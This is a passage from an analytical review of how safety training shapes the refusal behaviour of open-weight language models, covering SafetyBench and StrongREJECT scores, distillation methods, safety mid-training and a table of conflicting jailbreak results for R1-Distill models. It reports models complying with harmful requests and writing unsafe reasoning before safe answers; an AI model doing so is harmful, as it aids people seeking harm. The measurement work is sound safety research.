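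*GLM-4.5* (2025) evaluates the safety of Zhipu's GLM-4.5 with SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. The model scored 89.87, compared with 90.48 for Moonshot's Kimi-K2 and 89.71 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The scores differ by less than one point, but choosing the safe answer from a list is a different skill from refusing a harmful request. Distilled models tested by In and colleagues could recognize harm about as well as Instruct models and still comply with harmful requests. The SafetyBench results also can't show which part of the training produced them.

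Reflection AI discloses more in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes its first open-weight model. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the SFT data for the model Reflection used as its alignment and safety teacher. As with STAR-1, the reasoning traces were written with reference to a safety policy that was then left out of the training examples. Reflection also used RL for safety. Averaged over harm categories and conversation turns, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

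At least part of the second premise is true for Beam, because Reflection used supervised safety traces to train it. But Reflection also used RL, so we can't tell from Beam's final scores how much either contributed. We also can't judge the safety data's importance from its small share of the training data, because a thousand examples were enough to change the R1-Distill models dramatically.

### Removing safety data from a full recipe

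The academic experiments add safety data to a finished model. The complementary experiment is to train one model with a developer's full recipe and a second with the same recipe minus the safety examples. Replacing those examples with the same number of harmless ones would keep the amount of training constant. If the second model is much less safe, the safety data were necessary in that recipe. If it is almost as safe, something else in the recipe can produce most of the same safety.

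Removing refusals from the training takes more than deleting a dataset labeled "safety", because they can be scattered through general chat data, such as the DeepSeek-V3 examples that DeepSeek reused for its distilled models. The student can also learn to refuse from a safe teacher. In Alibaba's two-phase distillation, deleting refusals from the teacher's written responses might achieve little if the second phase includes harmful requests and moves the student toward the teacher's probabilities of refusing them.

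DeepSeek had the models for a related comparison. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores on 20 benchmarks for R1 and three intermediate versions, but none is a safety test. The last intermediate version, Dev3, had completed the large SFT round but not the final RL stage. Testing both Dev3 and R1 on StrongREJECT would show how much safety changed during that stage. Isolating the effect of the harmlessness rewards would require another run without the 12,000 harmlessness questions, because the same stage also trained R1 to be more helpful and raised its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general responses, from 62.1 to 87.6.

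*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) comes closer to a removal experiment. It adds safety training between pretraining and SFT, then fine-tunes the models on data with no safety examples. Attack success rates remained low, so the SFT data did not need safety examples when an earlier stage had already taught the behavior. This is direct evidence that a model's safety does not have to come from SFT.

The extra mid-training stage also raised Qwen3-4B's average score on nine general tests, from 64.6 with SFT alone to 76.0 with the default form of mid-training followed by SFT. Some of the safety improvement could come from the same general gains. The experiment shows what mid-training can do in a recipe designed around it, but it doesn't show that Alibaba, OpenAI or any other developer made its models safe this way.

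### Comparing models with the same architecture

When no one can rerun a developer's recipe, researchers can compare existing models that differ mainly in their later training. Deniz and colleagues ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on more than 120 models. Their most striking comparison is between models that share a base architecture but were distilled differently. In off-policy distillation, a student model only imitates text its teacher has written, while in on-policy distillation the teacher corrects text the student has written. The adversarial robustness score fell from 56.9 to 2.6 out of 100 with off-policy distillation alone.

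Deniz and colleagues attribute the collapse to the missing on-policy phase. Without it, they argue, the model's predictions become too concentrated on a few next words, which makes it brittle when a prompt is slightly unusual. DeepSeek's distilled models trained only on written examples, while Alibaba's small Qwen3 models went through both phases. If the same effect applied to refusals, the distillation method could explain some of the safety gap between the two developers, regardless of the safety data each used.

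The robustness test, however, uses AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, in which small changes to a sentence are meant to make a model misjudge its sentiment or its relationship to another sentence. It does not measure refusals. These tasks have only a few possible answers, so guessing would normally score far above the model's 2.6. The attacks may have been unusually effective, or the model may have often failed to give a usable answer. In either case, the score is weak evidence about whether the model would help someone commit fraud.

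Two models with the same architecture may also have had different pretraining. The three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B share their pretraining, but their later training differed in too many ways to identify which part of it made QwQ so much safer.

### One model with two safety scores

Before anyone can explain a gap, they have to measure it. The disagreement between Jiang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues over R1-Distill-Llama-8B's StrongREJECT score is not an isolated case, and it is about twice as large for the 14B and 32B models:

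| Untreated model | StrongREJECT, Jiang | StrongREJECT, Wang | Difference in points | WildJailbreak, Jiang | WildJailbreak, Wang | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19.2% | 18.2% | −1.0 | 48.8% | 53.2% | 4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.4% | 36.1% | −0.3 | 49.6% | 50.0% | 0.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.6% | 59.1% | 12.5 | 48.8% | 53.2% | 4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 42.8% | 68.4% | 25.6 | 54.8% | 60.0% | 5.2 |
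| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.5% | 74.1% | 23.6 | 57.2% | 58.4% | 1.2 |

The differences are too large for the number of test requests or sampling error to explain. Jiang and colleagues list 310 StrongREJECT requests and Wang and colleagues list 313 in their results, but three extra requests could change a score by only about one point. Sampling error is roughly six points either way for a score near 50%, and the two groups used essentially the same requests.

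The groups may have used different versions of the judge, Llama Guard. Neither gives a version number, but Jiang and colleagues cite the 2023 paper that introduced it, while Wang and colleagues cite Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models. The version could matter, since Deniz and colleagues treat Llama Guard 1 to 4 as separate judges, each with its own categories of harm.

Another uncertainty is whether the judge read the reasoning trace. Jiang and colleagues define a response as the trace and the answer together, but Wang and colleagues don't specify whether their judge saw the trace. Including the trace can have a large effect on the results. When Jiang and colleagues tested R1 and its students on StrongREJECT, 22.4% of responses had an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer. In DeepSeek's HarmBench test of R1 without the external filter, hiding the trace raised the score from 35.0% to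 58.0%.

Neither difference has been shown to cause the disagreement. An explanation would also have to account for why the papers nearly agree on the 1.5B and 7B models but disagree so much on the 14B and 32B models, and why they disagree much less on WildJailbreak. The descriptions of the experiments, including the training settings and prompts in the appendices, don't resolve this. The groups could settle much of it by exchanging saved responses and scoring each set with both judges, once with the traces and once without.

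The choice of starting score can change how important safety data appears. Jiang and colleagues scored QwQ at 97.1% and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at 50.5%, a gap of 46.6 points. Wang and colleagues scored R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at 74.1%, and using their score instead reduces the gap to 23.0 points. A dataset that added 20 points would close 43% of the first gap but 87% of the second, even though the dataset and both developers' training were the same.
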